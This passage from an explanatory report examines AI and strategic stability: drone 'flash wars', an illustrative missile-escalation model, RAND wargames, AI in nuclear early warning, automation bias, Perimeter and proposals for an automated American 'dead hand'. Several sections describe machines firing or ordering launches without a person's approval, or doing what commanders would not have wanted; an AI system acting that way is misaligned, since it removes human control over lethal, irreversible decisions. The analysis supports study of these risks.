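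Kirilenko and the regulators both described feedback in which programs that each followed a simple rule drove prices down faster than people could understand why. The comparison with war depends on that feedback, whoever is right about the trigger. A later flash crash, in 2013, looks more like a false warning of attack, because it came after hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House.

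### From trading programs to weapons

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Altmann and Sauer argued that weapons could interact in the same way. Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a political scientist, both belong to a group that campaigns for limits on military robots. They imagined two swarms of armed drones close together during a severe political crisis. Each swarm might lose its weapons if it didn't evade or answer an attack within a fraction of a second. Its software might mistake sunlight for a rocket flame, or misread a sudden turn by the other side, and open fire.

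They also gave an everyday example from 2011, when two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other and raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million. Nobody bought it, and one of the sellers eventually intervened.

Altmann and Sauer took their main lesson from the Cold War's false alarms, which people caught because they had time to double-check. Autonomous weapons would react faster by removing that time. No one could test the two swarms together beforehand either, since enemies do not share their software. Borning had made the same objection about American and Soviet warning systems.

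Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, used the term "flash war" in Foreign Policy in 2018. He pointed out that battlefields have no equivalent of the circuit breakers that suspend stock market trading when a price moves too quickly.

CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) adds that weapons could start a flash war without malfunctioning, because a machine might follow its programming exactly and still do something its commander would not have wanted. Soldiers can interpret an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but CNAS thought machines could not. AI systems have since become much better at following broad instructions, though a drone that has to react within a second will probably still follow a fixed rule. CNAS also expected pressure for speed to affect software that only advises commanders.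 CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* warns that defence planners might rely on brittle recommendations whose reasoning they cannot inspect.

### Eighty missiles in six seconds

Suppose countries A and B each have 20 drones over a disputed strait, each carrying two missiles. Both countries have programmed their drones to answer every launch they detect by firing two missiles one second later. The forces are 6 kilometres apart, so a missile takes 10 seconds to arrive. A supervisor needs 20 seconds to understand an alert and give an order. The numbers are illustrative.

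| Time | Event | Where a person could intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Before the patrol | Commanders choose the return-fire rule and the patrol area | Either country could choose a slower rule or keep its drones further away |
| 0 seconds | One of A's drones mistakes sunlight for a missile launch | A's supervisor could reject the alert, but only if the drones had to wait for approval |
| 1 second | A's drones fire 2 missiles | A's supervisor could abort the missiles in flight if they allowed it, but has only 10 seconds |
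| 2 seconds | B's drones detect the launches and fire 4 | B's supervisor could hold fire, but only if the drones had to wait for approval |
| 3 to 6 seconds | The two sides fire 8, 16, 30 and 20 more, and run out | Nobody has time |
| 11 to 16 seconds | The missiles arrive | Nobody has time |
| 20 seconds | The supervisors understand the first alert | They can report what happened |
| Minutes or hours later | Both governments learn of their losses | Leaders can seek an explanation or order a larger attack |

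Only the first warning was false. B's drones detected a real attack, and a supervisor who checked their sensors would have found them working correctly.

The exchange grows because each launch draws more than one reply. If *r* is the average number of missiles fired in answer to each launch, and nobody runs out, then:

*missiles in the nth reply = rⁿ*

With *r* at 2, the number of replies would double each time. With *r* at 1, the drones would fire one missile a second, or 20 by the time the supervisors could act. With *r* at one half, the exchange would die out after an average of one missile in total.

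The rule's timing matters even more, because a drone that waited for a missile to hit something would not have fired at sunlight. The choice between firing on detection and waiting for a hit is a small version of the choice between launching on warning and riding out an attack, and waiting carries the same risk of losing weapons.

Altmann and Sauer acknowledged that this kind of escalation requires both sides' forces to be automated. If B's drones had waited for a person to decide, the clash would have ended with A's first two missiles unless B's commanders chose to continue it.

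### Where the comparison breaks down

No organisation is in a position to stop two armed forces the way an exchange can stop trading. Every E-mini order went through one exchange, which could stop all of them at once, and the exchange's own safeguard caused the pause. Altmann and Sauer credited circuit breakers set up by the authorities, but according to FOW none of the market-wide breakers triggered that day. The exchanges could also cancel absurd trades after the market closed, under rules the traders shared, but nobody can undo a missile strike on a ship.

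War does have some brakes that markets lack. Forces run out of missiles, and most weapons take time to arrive. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour needs 20 minutes to travel 300 kilometres. If a machine took 1 second to order the launch and a person took 20, the machine would make the whole attack less than 2% faster:

*(1,220 − 1,201) ÷ 1,220 = 1.6%*

At the drones' range of 6 kilometres, the same saving would be large:

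*(30 − 11) ÷ 30 = 63%*

Decision speed should therefore matter most at short range and in cyber operations, where an attack takes almost no time to arrive. An automated defence could strike back at the apparent source of a cyberattack before anyone had read the alert, and that source might be a hijacked computer in a third country. But the attacker may have spent months preparing, so only part of even a cyber conflict would happen at machine speed.

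It is hard to imagine a whole war with missiles, ships and aircraft ending before leaders hear of it. A clash like the one between the drones is much easier to imagine, and it could set off a slower and larger war. People would make the later decisions, but they would be responding to an apparent attack with little idea of how it began.

CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) observes that few major wars have started through accidental encounters between ships or aircraft, but it gives reasons to think a clash between the United States and China would be more dangerous. The two governments would probably disagree about whose waters it happened in, and they were not using their military hotlines as Washington and Moscow had. Each would also gain a great deal by striking first. A surprise missile attack can make the smaller navy the larger one within minutes, and China's land-based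 missiles would do the most damage to aircraft still parked together at their bases.

This crisis stability problem would exist even without autonomous weapons, but automated forces would add another way for the crisis to begin. They might also raise the nuclear risk. Horowitz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that leaders who expect to lose a conventional war very quickly have more reason to adopt launch on warning.

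Horowitz, a political scientist, also gives the opposing argument that leaders and militaries have good reasons not to deploy forces that might start a war by themselves. Leaders want to control escalation, and militaries want weapons that work. Nuclear powers also already plan for the possibility of a rapid conventional defeat. Horowitz thinks there is too little evidence to settle the matter. The argument for restraint is more convincing for nuclear weapons than for cheap drones, because a commander may accept a risk with a drone that nobody would accept with a nuclear missile.

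### RAND's wargame

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND simulated such a conflict in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players used crewed and uncrewed forces in a conventional conflict and could choose how much autonomy to give their machines. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation.

The players also changed the machines' settings to show resolve. This is worrying because it gives machines more freedom when a mistake would be most dangerous, much as a nuclear alert removes some of the usual checks. It may also fail as a signal, since an opponent cannot easily see how the other side has set its software. RAND expected machines to be particularly bad at interpreting attempts to calm a conflict down.

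Other results were less alarming. Players did not necessarily think an ally was less committed when it replaced crewed forces with uncrewed ones, though crewed forces seemed better at deterring an attack.

RAND called the study exploratory and recommended playing more scenarios. One wargame can show how escalation could happen, but not how often it would. The result also depends on how the designers expect machines to behave, and players who lose only imaginary forces may take risks that real commanders would avoid.

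### Limits, pauses and distance

In the drone example, if each force could fire only four missiles automatically before a person had to approve more, the two sides would fire 8 missiles instead of 80. If only A had this limit, the total would be 12, but A would fire 4 and B would fire 8. A military that expects a real attack would not want to limit itself while its opponent could fire twice as many missiles.

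Altmann and Sauer considered an agreement among the leading powers to limit or prevent encounters between swarms and to put nuclear weapons off limits as targets. They doubted that any country with such weapons would accept the loss of military capability. A cap on the first few seconds of firing would take away much less capability, so countries may be more likely to accept it. But like other limits on military software, the cap would be hard to verify.

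The stock market's pauses are harder to copy in war. Kirilenko and colleagues recommended short trading halts followed by a coordinated reopening, and an exchange has to impose both. Without one, each side would have to program its own pause and hope that the other did not exploit it. This would work in the drone example, because neither force fires unless it detects a launch, but not against drones programmed to keep attacking.

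Distance is a simpler remedy. CNAS's 2024 report recommends defining zones that armed uncrewed systems would stay out of. If the two drone forces stayed 60 kilometres apart, the same missile would take 100 seconds to arrive, and a supervisor could finish a 20-second check with time to spare:

*10 − 20 = −10 seconds at 6 kilometres*

*100 − 20 = 80 seconds at 60 kilometres*

The drones would still have to wait for the supervisor, but waiting would no longer mean losing them. The political drawback is that countries send forces to disputed waters to show they have a right to be there, so a government may see accepting an exclusion zone as giving up its claim.

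### An agreement on incidents

In *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, Kahn proposed an Autonomous Incidents Agreement that would include a procedure for handling skirmishes involving autonomous systems. Horowitz supports the idea and would also have countries use the agreement to share information about the systems they deploy. It would be modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for American and Soviet ships and aircraft that met at sea.

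That agreement made collisions rarer and less serious, but Soviet warships still deliberately bumped American ones in the 1980s. It also has a gap around uncrewed aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and collided with it. Those actions would have broken the agreement if the Reaper had carried a crew, according to CNAS (2024). Closing the gap would make the rules clearer, but it probably would not stop a pilot who meant to interfere.

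Rules can limit a clash even when they fail to prevent it. India and China had agreements restricting weapons along their border, and when their troops fought there in 2020, they used fists and clubs instead of guns. But scenario exercises described in War on the Rocks suggest that such measures may not work in a full-blown crisis. The exercises also suggest that uncrewed systems could make a crisis more stable, perhaps because leaders can accept the loss of a drone more easily than the death of a pilot.

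An incidents agreement could not interrupt a six-second exchange of missiles, but it could keep the drones further apart beforehand and give officials an agreed way to explain afterwards what had happened. A government that had just lost 20 drones would want proof of that explanation. Altmann and Sauer suggested fitting weapons with "glass boxes", which would securely record the data passing between a weapon and its operators. They intended the recordings to help enforce a ban on autonomous weapons, but the same data could show that A's drone had fired at sunlight. A would have to hand over the recording before B's leaders decided how to respond, and doing so would give an enemy details of how A's drones detect targets.

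## Does AI in early warning give leaders more time or less?

Faster software for nuclear early warning might give leaders more time to think. A person still has to give the launch order, unlike in a flash war, where machines would act before anyone could stop them. Whether leaders gain time depends on which part of the work the software speeds up and how governments use the minutes saved.

Computers have filtered warning data for decades. According to *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), the early northern radars automatically picked possible missiles out of cluttered echoes, and by the 1970s American satellites could automatically tell a rocket's heat from its background. Machine learning extends this automation to jobs that people used to do.

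### Five jobs before a launch decision

Early-warning sensors already use simple forms of AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile.

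The most specific plan dates from September 2026, when the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for software to combine satellite, radar, video and intelligence data on space and missile threats. DIU's request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, requires data to appear on a screen within five seconds of arriving, and preferably within two. The software must also feed automated command systems directly. The request does not mention nuclear weapons, and no such system is in service yet.

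| Job | What AI could do | In use or planned by late 2026 | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a launch | Separate missiles from debris, reflections and other clutter | Simple AI in some sensors; software to reduce false tracks | Compare a launch's heat with that of known missiles; recognise a faulty sensor |
| Combine sensor data | Match reports from satellites, radars and intelligence | DIU's request | Use the result in nuclear warning |
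| Assess intent | Judge a launch against the political and military situation | No known role in nuclear warning; analysts use AI in conventional war | Predict an opponent's reactions |
| Draft options | Prepare and compare responses | US Strategic Command is exploring ways to speed up human decisions | Run wargames during a crisis |
| Communicate | Keep orders moving despite jamming or cyberattack | AI in the cybersecurity of nuclear networks | Software that reroutes messages and repairs links by itself |

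The entry on cybersecurity comes from Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, and most of the proposals for the last three jobs come from Hays. In TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*, Air Force and Space Force officers similarly hope AI will speed up decisions and deliver orders securely.

Accounts conflict on how far nuclear states have moved toward putting AI into their command systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) described the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to do so, but named no particular system. Scharre and Depp thought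 in June 2026 that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon.

Part of the disagreement is probably about definitions, such as whether a sensor that filters its own data with machine learning counts as nuclear command. Hays gives the most careful description of the United States, writing that the government has made no explicit decision to put AI at the points where people make the critical choices.

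### The case that AI buys time

A president facing an attack by land-based missiles would have about eight minutes for assessment, conference and decision. In June 1980, officers needed about three minutes to recognise that warning data was false. If software cut the time for checking the data to one minute, the time left for everything else would grow from five minutes to seven.

Horowitz argues that time regained in this way could let leaders deliberate instead of making snap judgments. It might also ease the pressure to act on a false warning.

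AI can save less time in detection. Satellites already register a launch shortly after lift-off, and software can't make a radar detect a missile below the radar's horizon. Most of the wait for a second sensor is the time the missile takes to come into the radar's view.

Using AI to identify faults faster looks more promising. Agahi suggests software could monitor sensors for odd readings and tell operators when equipment has failed. This would have been valuable under the NORAD rules Blair described, which treated an unexplained outage in a crisis as a sign of attack. It would have helped less on 3 June 1980, when SAC's alert continued for half an hour after NORAD had reported that no sensor had detected a launch.

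Warrior Maven's *Pentagon STRATCOM Commander Says Humans Will Control Nuclear Weapons* paraphrases General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, as saying that AI could give the president options in minutes instead of hours. That could matter a great deal in a crisis lasting several days. It would not save any of the eight minutes in a launch on warning, because the president would choose from plans that officers had written long before.

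### Where the saved minutes could go

A government could use the time AI saves to launch sooner, or to plan for launches that used to be impossible, instead of giving it to its leader. For example, a missile fired from a submarine close to the coast leaves at most three minutes to assess the warning, confer and decide. If software assessed the warning in a few seconds, the president would have almost all of that time to confer and decide. But a president who previously had to ride out such an attack would now have less than three minutes to decide whether to launch before the missile landed.

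Hays warns that faster processing might lead officers to bypass the sensors they need to confirm a first report. He advises putting resilience and redundancy ahead of speed. Some of the current delay is deliberate. For instance, the coded locks on American nuclear weapons add steps that give people a last chance to check an order.

People also need time to question an AI's output. An assessment that blends satellite data, radar tracks and intelligence reports might be correct for reasons that nobody could reconstruct in two minutes. DIU wants its software to show its reasoning, the sources of its data and a confidence score. These features would help, though Hays expects explanations to get harder as AI becomes more capable. A confidence score can also mislead people. In 1960, NORAD's computer reported an attack with 99.9 percent certainty when its radar had detected the moon.

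Training data is another difficulty. Horowitz points out that there is no large collection of real nuclear attacks, so developers would have to use simulated ones. Software can learn to recognize a launch from decades of missile tests and space launches, but those don't show what a government does in the hours before a nuclear attack. Agahi likewise thinks AI may detect missiles well but lack the context to judge whether a launch is a threat. An opponent could also hack the software or feed it false signals.

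AI could give one side more time to decide by reducing the other's. If software helped American forces track Russian or Chinese missile trucks and submarines, those governments might fear a disarming strike and feel they had to launch early. Horowitz doubts that such tracking would work as well as they might fear. An attacker would have to find all the launchers at once and hit them before they moved, and underwater drones have limited power and poor communications. But Shanahan observes that a loss of confidence in a country's ability to retaliate could itself increase the incentive to strike first. A government might therefore shorten its own decision time even if the tracking system did not work.

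### Why an accurate detector is mostly wrong

Attacks are so rare that even a very good detector will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that officers have to judge 100 suspicious events a year, a little more than the 78 conferences NORAD held on possible threats in 1979, and that a real attack comes once a century. Over that century there would be about 10,000 harmless events. A detector that recognises 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events would raise about 100 false alarms for the one real attack.

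*False alarms: 10,000 × 1% = 100*

*Attacks detected: 1 × 99% = 0.99*

*Chance that an alarm is real: 0.99 ÷ (100 + 0.99) = about 1%*

The detector classifies 99% of events correctly, but 99% of its alarms are false because harmless events outnumber attacks by 10,000 to one. The next table compares ways to reduce the share of false alarms. It assumes that each sensor still recognises 99% of attacks and that, where there are two sensors, both must detect an attack to raise an alarm.

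| Warning system | False alarms in a century | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor that flags 1% of harmless events | 100 | 1% |
| One better sensor that flags 0.1% | 10 | 9% |
| Two independent sensors that each flag 1% | 1 | 50% |
| The same two sensors, but a tenth of the first one's false alarms also fool the second | About 11 | 8% |
| Two independent sensors that each flag 0.1% | 0.01 | 99% |

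A tenfold improvement in one sensor helps much less than adding an ordinary second sensor whose errors are independent of the first's. If AI improved both sensors separately, nearly every alarm would be real. But their errors could become correlated if developers used the same program for both sensors or trained two programs on the same simulated attacks. A system that merges the sensors' output before anyone sees it has the same weakness. Keeping the two results separate until an officer has compared them would be safer.

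Requiring two sensors to agree slightly increases the number of attacks missed. If each sensor detects 99% of attacks, both will detect about 98%. A planner who fears a surprise attack more than a false alarm may consider that too many misses.

The odds that an alarm is real also change in a crisis. An alarm from the first sensor would be right half the time if one suspicious event in 100 were a real attack, but only 9% of the time if one in 1,000 were. NORAD therefore had some reason to consider strategic intelligence when it judged a warning, but nobody knew the true proportion. Shanahan worries that AI could influence this judgment from outside the nuclear system. Officials might rely on an intelligence assessment without knowing that a language model had helped shape it.

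### Petrov and the five missiles

The best-known case of a person overruling a warning computer happened on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre that monitored the new Oko warning satellites. The system reported one American missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it had malfunctioned, and he was right. The usual explanation is that a satellite had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the heat of rocket engines.

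Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He also admitted he had not been sure and put the odds at about even.

People still disagree about how close this came to war. Horowitz writes that war "could have easily resulted" if Petrov had trusted the machine. But Petrov's job was to report an attack, and he had no authority to launch anything. In 2006 the Russian mission to the United Nations said that neither country would have used nuclear weapons on the word of a single warning system, and that one officer therefore could not have started or prevented a war. Moscow had an obvious interest in saying so, but Podvig's doubts about whether the Soviet Union planned to launch on warning also make the popular story less certain. It is safer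 to say that Petrov kept a false report from going further less than four weeks after Soviet forces had shot down the Korean airliner, when Soviet leaders might have been inclined to believe it.

Petrov's reasoning would not work in every false alarm. At NORAD in November 1979, the screens showed 1,400 missiles, so the size of the attack gave officers no reason to doubt it. Horowitz fears that a military with complete trust in its AI might remove the watch officer, or that a future officer in Petrov's position might stay at the desk but leave the judgment to the machine.

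### What the person in the loop did in June 1980

Podvig argues, mainly from the June 1980 alarms, that keeping a person in the loop guarantees very little. Officers could see from satellites and radars that no attack was under way, yet they gave great weight to a screen full of meaningless numbers.

Podvig attributes this largely to procedure. The officers followed checklists that assumed a Soviet attack could come at any minute and gave them no option to say that a machine was behaving strangely and shouldn't be trusted. On 6 June SAC sent its crews to start their engines again, although NORAD's computers had produced the same kind of error three days earlier. It kept its alert going for 13 minutes after the Pentagon's conference ended. Podvig thinks the assumption of an imminent attack also affects what officers regard as sound judgment, so just telling them to use their judgment would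 not solve the problem.

He then asks the reader to imagine a sophisticated AI assessment in place of the numbers. A doubtful officer could still telephone NORAD, but the call might not resolve the doubt if nobody there knew how the software had reached its conclusion.

What happened after the 1980 alarms mostly supports Podvig, although one can object that people did stop those alarms, since no bomber took off. False warnings stopped setting off alerts after SAC told its duty officer to check the sensors first. There had been a person in the loop all along, but now that person followed a different procedure. NORAD's repairs also helped.

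### Do soldiers trust machines too much?

Officers may also go along with a machine when no rule requires it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should cast doubt on it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence missiles attacked friendly aircraft, including a British Tornado. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* lists these attacks among the most serious cases in which the bias may have played a part. The paper also cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss a problem that the automation did not point out. Experience alone may therefore not protect a watch officer from the bias.

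*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's CSET research centre, compares the Army's Patriot system with the Navy's Aegis to examine how an organisation's policies and procedures contribute to automation bias. The paper fits Podvig's argument, but case studies of accidents leave out the times people correctly overruled a machine or correctly trusted it.

The experimental evidence is more mixed. *Black Box Warfare* reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a purpose-built close copy of a real AI targeting system, according to its abstract as quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). It found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on software, especially when a strike might cause a lot of civilian harm. Features that explained the AI's output reduced this reluctance. Explanations are useful if they help people tell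 good advice from bad, but they could also make people more willing to accept both.

The Israeli result is hard to reconcile with the officer in Gaza who called himself a "stamp of approval". Perhaps people behave more carefully in an experiment than after weeks of reviewing dozens of targets a day. Commanders' expectations may also matter. An article in War on the Rocks argues that where an institution rewards speed, AI can narrow the options before a commander knows anyone has made a choice. Even an officer who distrusted the software would then be choosing from its list.

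People's trust in AI also depends on how much they know about it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave an identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. The results strongly supported their prediction that people who know almost nothing about AI are the most averse to it, those who know a little trust it too much, and the bias levels off among those who know a lot. If this holds for soldiers, a short training course on AI could make watch officers more likely to accept a false warning.

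Few researchers have tested soldiers directly. In May 2025 a team gave a similar task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and compared them with 702 members of the public. According to Defense One (2026), one hypothesis was that the pressures of battle would make military personnel more inclined to trust a faulty system. Cadets answering a survey are not under those pressures, so the comparison is better evidence of the attitudes future officers start with than of how they would behave with five minutes to decide.

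In nuclear warning, AI that recognises false alarms saves time only if officers believe it when it reports no attack. If they trust software least when the stakes are highest, they will repeat the check by hand, and checking will take as long as before. A government could order them to accept such reports without checking, but then an attacker who deceived the software could hide a real launch.

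## Why would a state let machines fire without waiting for a person?

When software only assesses a warning, a person still gives the launch order. A government might let machines fire without a person's approval because it fears an attack will kill its leaders before they can respond, because it wants to make a threat that nobody can withdraw, or because it needs to shoot down missiles that arrive too fast for people to aim at them.

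### Perimeter

In the 1960s the Soviet General Staff sent launch orders over the general-purpose military communication system, according to Podvig (2025). By the 1970s Soviet planners feared that a sudden American strike would destroy the high command and leave thousands of surviving warheads with nobody to order their launch. In response, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand. Bruce Blair revealed it in the New York Times after interviewing Russians who had designed and operated it.

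On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, explained that the first was a command rocket, which carries a radio transmitter to send launch orders. The General Staff had activated a radio station by sending it part of the codes that unlock the missiles. A signal from the station launched the command rocket, which relayed the launch order from space to the second missile, in Kazakhstan. That missile then flew towards Kamchatka. In a war, the same signals would have launched missiles from across the Soviet Union without any action by local crews.

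In *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), the journalist Nicholas Thompson described the conditions for a launch. His main source was Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped build the system.

| Step | What happens | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | A senior official switches the system on in a crisis | Leave it off |
| Detection | Sensors monitor shaking, radiation and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil | Nothing |
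| Check for survivors | If a link to the General Staff still works and 15 minutes to an hour pass without further signs of attack, the system shuts down | Surviving leaders can give their own orders |
| Transfer | If the links are dead, launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in a deep bunker | Launch or hold fire |
| Launch | Command rockets radio orders to the surviving missiles | Nothing |

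Former Soviet officials disagree about whether the system needed the people in the bunker. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said in December 1992 that light, radioactivity and air pressure would trigger the launch and nobody would need to push a button. Nine months later Viktor Surikov, who said he and his staff had designed this automatic trigger, said it "was never realized". He said Marshal Sergei Akhromeev had rejected it on Korobushin's own advice. Both interviews appear in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a collection made for the Pentagon.

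Surikov is probably right that his design was rejected, since he had little reason to invent this. Yarynich also said that the high command had turned down several fully automatic systems before 1985. David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet planners thought it too risky to leave this decision to computers and so "built the human firewall". In Blair's account, which falls between the two versions, a small team carried out some mechanical procedures and the rest was automatic.

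Perimeter may still be in service. Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, has said that it works and has been improved, but the National Security Archive thinks only declassified Russian records can show how it has changed.

The United States relied mainly on people to deal with the same fear. From 1961 to 1990 it kept a command aircraft airborne whose crew could launch missiles if an attack destroyed the centres on the ground. According to Blair, American commanders also had authority, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Those conditions closely resemble Perimeter's.

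### Does guaranteed retaliation buy time?

Yarynich told Nicholas Thompson that Perimeter was meant "to avoid a tragic mistake". After the Pershing II missiles arrived in West Germany in December 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between radar detection and impact. With Perimeter, a leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch the system on and wait. If the radar had detected a flock of geese, nothing would explode and the system would stand down. An explosion at home is also much easier to confirm than a launch thousands of kilometres away.

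Perimeter removed only part of the pressure to launch early. It could send a launch order after Moscow was destroyed, but only to the missiles that had survived. Surikov said that well-informed Soviet leaders doubted that their missiles and communications could survive an attack and respond effectively. He believed they preferred to strike first, which Korobushin denied.

Korobushin said his main objective had been a control system that could launch missiles as soon as sensors detected an attack. Soviet officers considered an attack confirmed when radar established the incoming missiles' path, about 14 minutes before the first impact. An order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, and the missiles there needed 60 seconds to get ready.

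*14 minutes − 13 seconds − 60 seconds = 12 minutes 47 seconds*

Soviet leaders would therefore have had nearly 13 minutes to decide, compared with about eight for an American president. Korobushin's testimony supports Blair's view that launch on warning was central to Soviet strategy, though Podvig disputes that view. The testimony also suggests that Perimeter supplemented launch on warning rather than replacing it. Thompson reports no case of a leader who waited because of Perimeter.

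The system also added a new way to launch by mistake. When Hines asked whether an earthquake might trigger it, Korobushin answered that it was switched off and would be activated only in a crisis. That prevents accidents in peacetime but concentrates the risk in the most dangerous periods. One nuclear explosion near Moscow, from an accident or a small strike, could meet two of the conditions for a launch at once by setting off the sensors and cutting the links to the General Staff.

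The decision would then fall to whoever was on duty, perhaps a minister or a 25-year-old junior officer. That person would have no superior to call and would probably believe the country's leaders were dead. Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do in the bunker, and Yarynich could not say whether he would launch.

Perimeter probably made a mistaken war less likely if having it would have led Soviet leaders to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating, but if they still planned to launch on warning, it mostly added a second way for a war to start by mistake.

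Perimeter remained secret until after the Soviet Union collapsed. It could still restrain Soviet leaders, who knew about it. But Hoffman thought the secrecy was a dangerous mistake, because American planners could not be deterred by a system they did not know about. They might have believed that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation.

### An American "dead hand"

Lowther and McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) that the United States may need an automated system of its own. They worried about stealthy cruise missiles and manoeuvrable hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. They expected a president to have at most six minutes to decide. Under their proposal, the president would approve responses in advance, and AI would detect an attack, choose among those responses and order the launch.

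Despite the article's title, the proposed American system is closer to automatic launch on warning than to Perimeter, because it would act on its own assessment of incoming missiles, while the Soviet system waited for nuclear explosions. Officers have mistaken the moon, test data and the output of a faulty chip for incoming missiles, and the proposed system would not require anyone to check its assessment.

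Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, described the idea as giving AI control over the launch button. Lowther and McGiffin were somewhat less committed to the idea than this suggests. They admitted that AI's failures were "numerous" and that it could not learn nuclear war by practice, the way a program had learned the board game Go. They also listed three alternatives: build forces that could absorb a first strike, strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, or put similar weapons near Russia and China to push them into negotiations.

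Automatic retaliation would not stop incoming warheads. It could save American lives only by deterring a first strike, and forces that could survive such a strike would deter it in the same way. The objection that absorbing a first strike would mean accepting the deaths of many Americans therefore applies to automatic retaliation as well.

In *Whither Skynet?*, Luke O'Brien (2019), an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, denied that the new weapons had changed much. He pointed out that Russia's Avangard glider is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile over a long route, so leaders would have more time before it arrived. Cruise missiles launched from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but they have been one for decades. O'Brien is right about flight time, but a glider flies lower than a ballistic missile, so ground radars will probably detect it later. Under the two-sensor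 rule, some of the extra minutes would be spent waiting for confirmation.

O'Brien also objected that the data could be false or missing. Go players can see every piece, but in a crisis an enemy has good reason to feed false information to American sensors, and fighting may destroy the sensors and communications that an automated system depends on. People would struggle with this too, but O'Brien saw no sign that a computer would do better. He was willing to use AI to sort intelligence. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet ship loading at a nuclear storage site and later unloading in Cuba, but its analysts did not connect them until January 1963.

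To protect the president's ability to respond, he preferred mobile command posts, backup communications and a presidential aircraft that could refuel in flight. Submarines could also carry a letter telling their commanders what to do if the government was gone. Like Perimeter, these measures address the fear that an attack could prevent a response, but they do so without automating the decision.

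### Threats that nobody can take back

A leader might also automate a launch to frighten an opponent. Carrying out a threat against a nuclear-armed country would invite a devastating reply, so that country may assume the threat is a bluff. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car has a good chance of winning. A leader who hands the launch to a computer gives up decision time on purpose, because being able to change one's mind weakens the threat.

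*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested this idea on British members of parliament and the public. In its scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would make the final decision to launch. In the other, Russia's AI would launch automatically if its warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

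The first study, in September 2023, gave each person one version. The second, in February 2024, removed the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would have the final say, which weakened the contrast. The third, in October 2024, showed both versions to every MP in random order. The table gives the effect of the automated threat compared with the ordinary one.

| | 800 members of the public | About 1,060 members of the public | 117 MPs |
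|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference; about 39% for both threats |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower; 20% strongly opposed it, up from 10.9% | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of a nuclear launch by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

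In an earlier version of *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) also compared both threats with a vaguer warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear use. Both explicit threats were more believable and more effective than the vague one, so some of the power of an automated threat comes from saying plainly that nuclear weapons will follow.

Between 42% and 47% of the public in the first study still supported crossing Putin's line. A simple model shows why a more believable threat might change few minds. Suppose people back down when:

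*chance of nuclear attack × harm from the attack > harm from backing down*

Someone who thinks a nuclear attack is twice as bad as abandoning Estonia would back down once the chance of an attack passed 50%, so a rise from 45% to 57% would change that person's mind. Someone who thinks an attack is ten times as bad would already have backed down at 10%, so the same rise would make no difference.

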